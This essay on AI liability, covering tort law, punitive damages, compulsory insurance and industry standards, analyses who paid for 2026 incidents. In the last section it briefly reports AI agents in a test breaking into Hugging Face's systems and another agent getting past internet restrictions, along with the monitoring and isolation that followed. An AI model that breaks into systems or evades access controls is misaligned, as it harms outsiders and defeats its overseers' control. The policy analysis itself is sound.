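OpenAI describes its own position similarly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said halting training hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to show adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a related call for international standards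 to solve collective action problems.

A common standard works only if others can check that developers are following it. OpenAI's proposal would base its limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce those limits. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

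Competition law is another difficulty, since rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had the strongest model at the time, should hold back its next major releases without promising to do so. A law requiring the delay would avoid the competition problem. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. If it succeeds, smaller competitors will have good reason to check that its standards reduce risk and don't merely keep them out.

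### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should also make its developer pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. They also have a 1 in 10 chance each year of a near miss that does $50 million of harm. After a near miss, the court would award $50 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. The developer's expected payment is then about $1 billion a year, which matches the expected harm from both kinds of event. This gives the developer a strong reason to reduce the danger without the court having to specify how.

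The award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would rise to $100 billion. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio here is 200 to 1. Congress or a state legislature might have to authorize such awards, and even then a developer could challenge them.

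The developer might also learn to avoid near misses without avoiding catastrophes. If a cheap fix halved the chance of a near miss but did not reduce the chance of a catastrophe, it would save the developer about $500 million a year, unless the court noticed and doubled the award. The proposal therefore works best when the same precautions prevent both. It also gives a developer a reason to hide near misses, so it needs strict reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers.

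Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous systems. Even a judgment-proof firm, which couldn't pay for an accident, would have to buy this insurance beforehand. An insurer that expects to pay for failures has reason to inspect the firm and charge careless developers more. If it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it will charge them all the same premium, which gives them no reason to take more care.

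A law can require audits without anyone estimating the cost of a catastrophe. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits of developers' compliance. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised or ignored an objection. But confirming that the developer followed its plan doesn't show that the plan works, and an auditor whom the developer hires and pays may hesitate to report that the plan doesn't work.

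### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a warning in Anthropic's registration statement that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose every risk it can think of, but insurers describe much the same limits.

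Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialize in AI put the largest companies' possible liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

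Losses far short of a catastrophe can already exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Some of the company's indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, also have no upper limit.

Insurers are withdrawing cover from businesses that use AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes one standard exclusion, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other injuries arising from the use of generative AI. These exclusions are optional, and the broker Aon estimates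 that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now cover falls under policies that don't mention AI.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called exclusions a "backward step" that will increase disputes, and says it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy changes to help develop a strong insurance market, which he thinks would speed up the use of AI.

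Like developers who try to apply the economic rule, insurers have little history of losses, and the technology changes before they can learn much from that history. Some AI policies exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models. The policies on sale still have some value as assurance. Hindustan Times reports that underwriters often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate, which amounts to an outside audit by someone with money at stake.

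Requiring $50 million of cover would hardly affect a developer with billions in revenue, which could already pay for a loss of that size, but a $10 billion requirement might be impossible to meet. Some people in the industry have called for the federal government to cover the largest liabilities. If it did so for free, it would weaken the incentive insurance is supposed to create. On the first curve, a developer responsible for only the first $1 billion of a $100 billion loss would spend $9.2 million on assurance, half the social optimum, and a failure would be 100 times as likely as at the optimum. If the government could measure the risk better than private insurers can, it could preserve some of the incentive by charging a premium that rises with risk.

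### Who paid for the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at attacking computers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also strengthened the isolation of its research computers, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

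In September, another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. By November, its policy was to train frontier models with no live internet access. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, so the delay shouldn't count as a response to them.

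These are costs to the developer. OpenAI's August post gives no figure for what the incident cost Hugging Face and mentions no payment to Hugging Face. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, which helps them limit the damage but doesn't compensate them for it.

The legal pressure that followed was mostly about safeguards and oversight rather than compensation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until it had safeguards approved by outsiders. Thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argued that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for how the company supervised its models and how quickly it resumed work. State attorneys general had secured commitments about such decisions when OpenAI restructured.

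OpenAI's response arguably fits the economic argument. The company learned that failures were more likely and more expensive than it had thought, and spent more on preventing them. It also acted on some warnings from its own tests and staff, including warnings about the long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision about Astra probably served its commercial interests too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

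On the less favorable reading, OpenAI made its most expensive changes only after its agents had harmed outsiders. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover all the training and other work in which models used tools, and it said its stronger safeguards dated from the July incident. If the company could extend its monitoring within weeks of the incident, it could probably have done much of that earlier.

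Both readings may be correct, because a company that follows the economic rule can end up waiting for a failure that society would have paid to prevent. Suppose extending the monitoring costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of a serious incident, which would cost the developer $500 million and society as a whole $5 billion. Before any incident, the developer puts the chance at 1% a year. Its expected saving from the monitoring is then only $2.5 million a year, so it doesn't buy it, although society's expected saving is $25 million. After an incident, the developer raises its estimate to 10%. Its own expected saving rises to $25 million a year, so it buys the monitoring.

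A developer that had expected to pay for all the harm would have bought the monitoring before the incident. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks even that is not enough. He complained that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and tries to minimize incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses. Thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.
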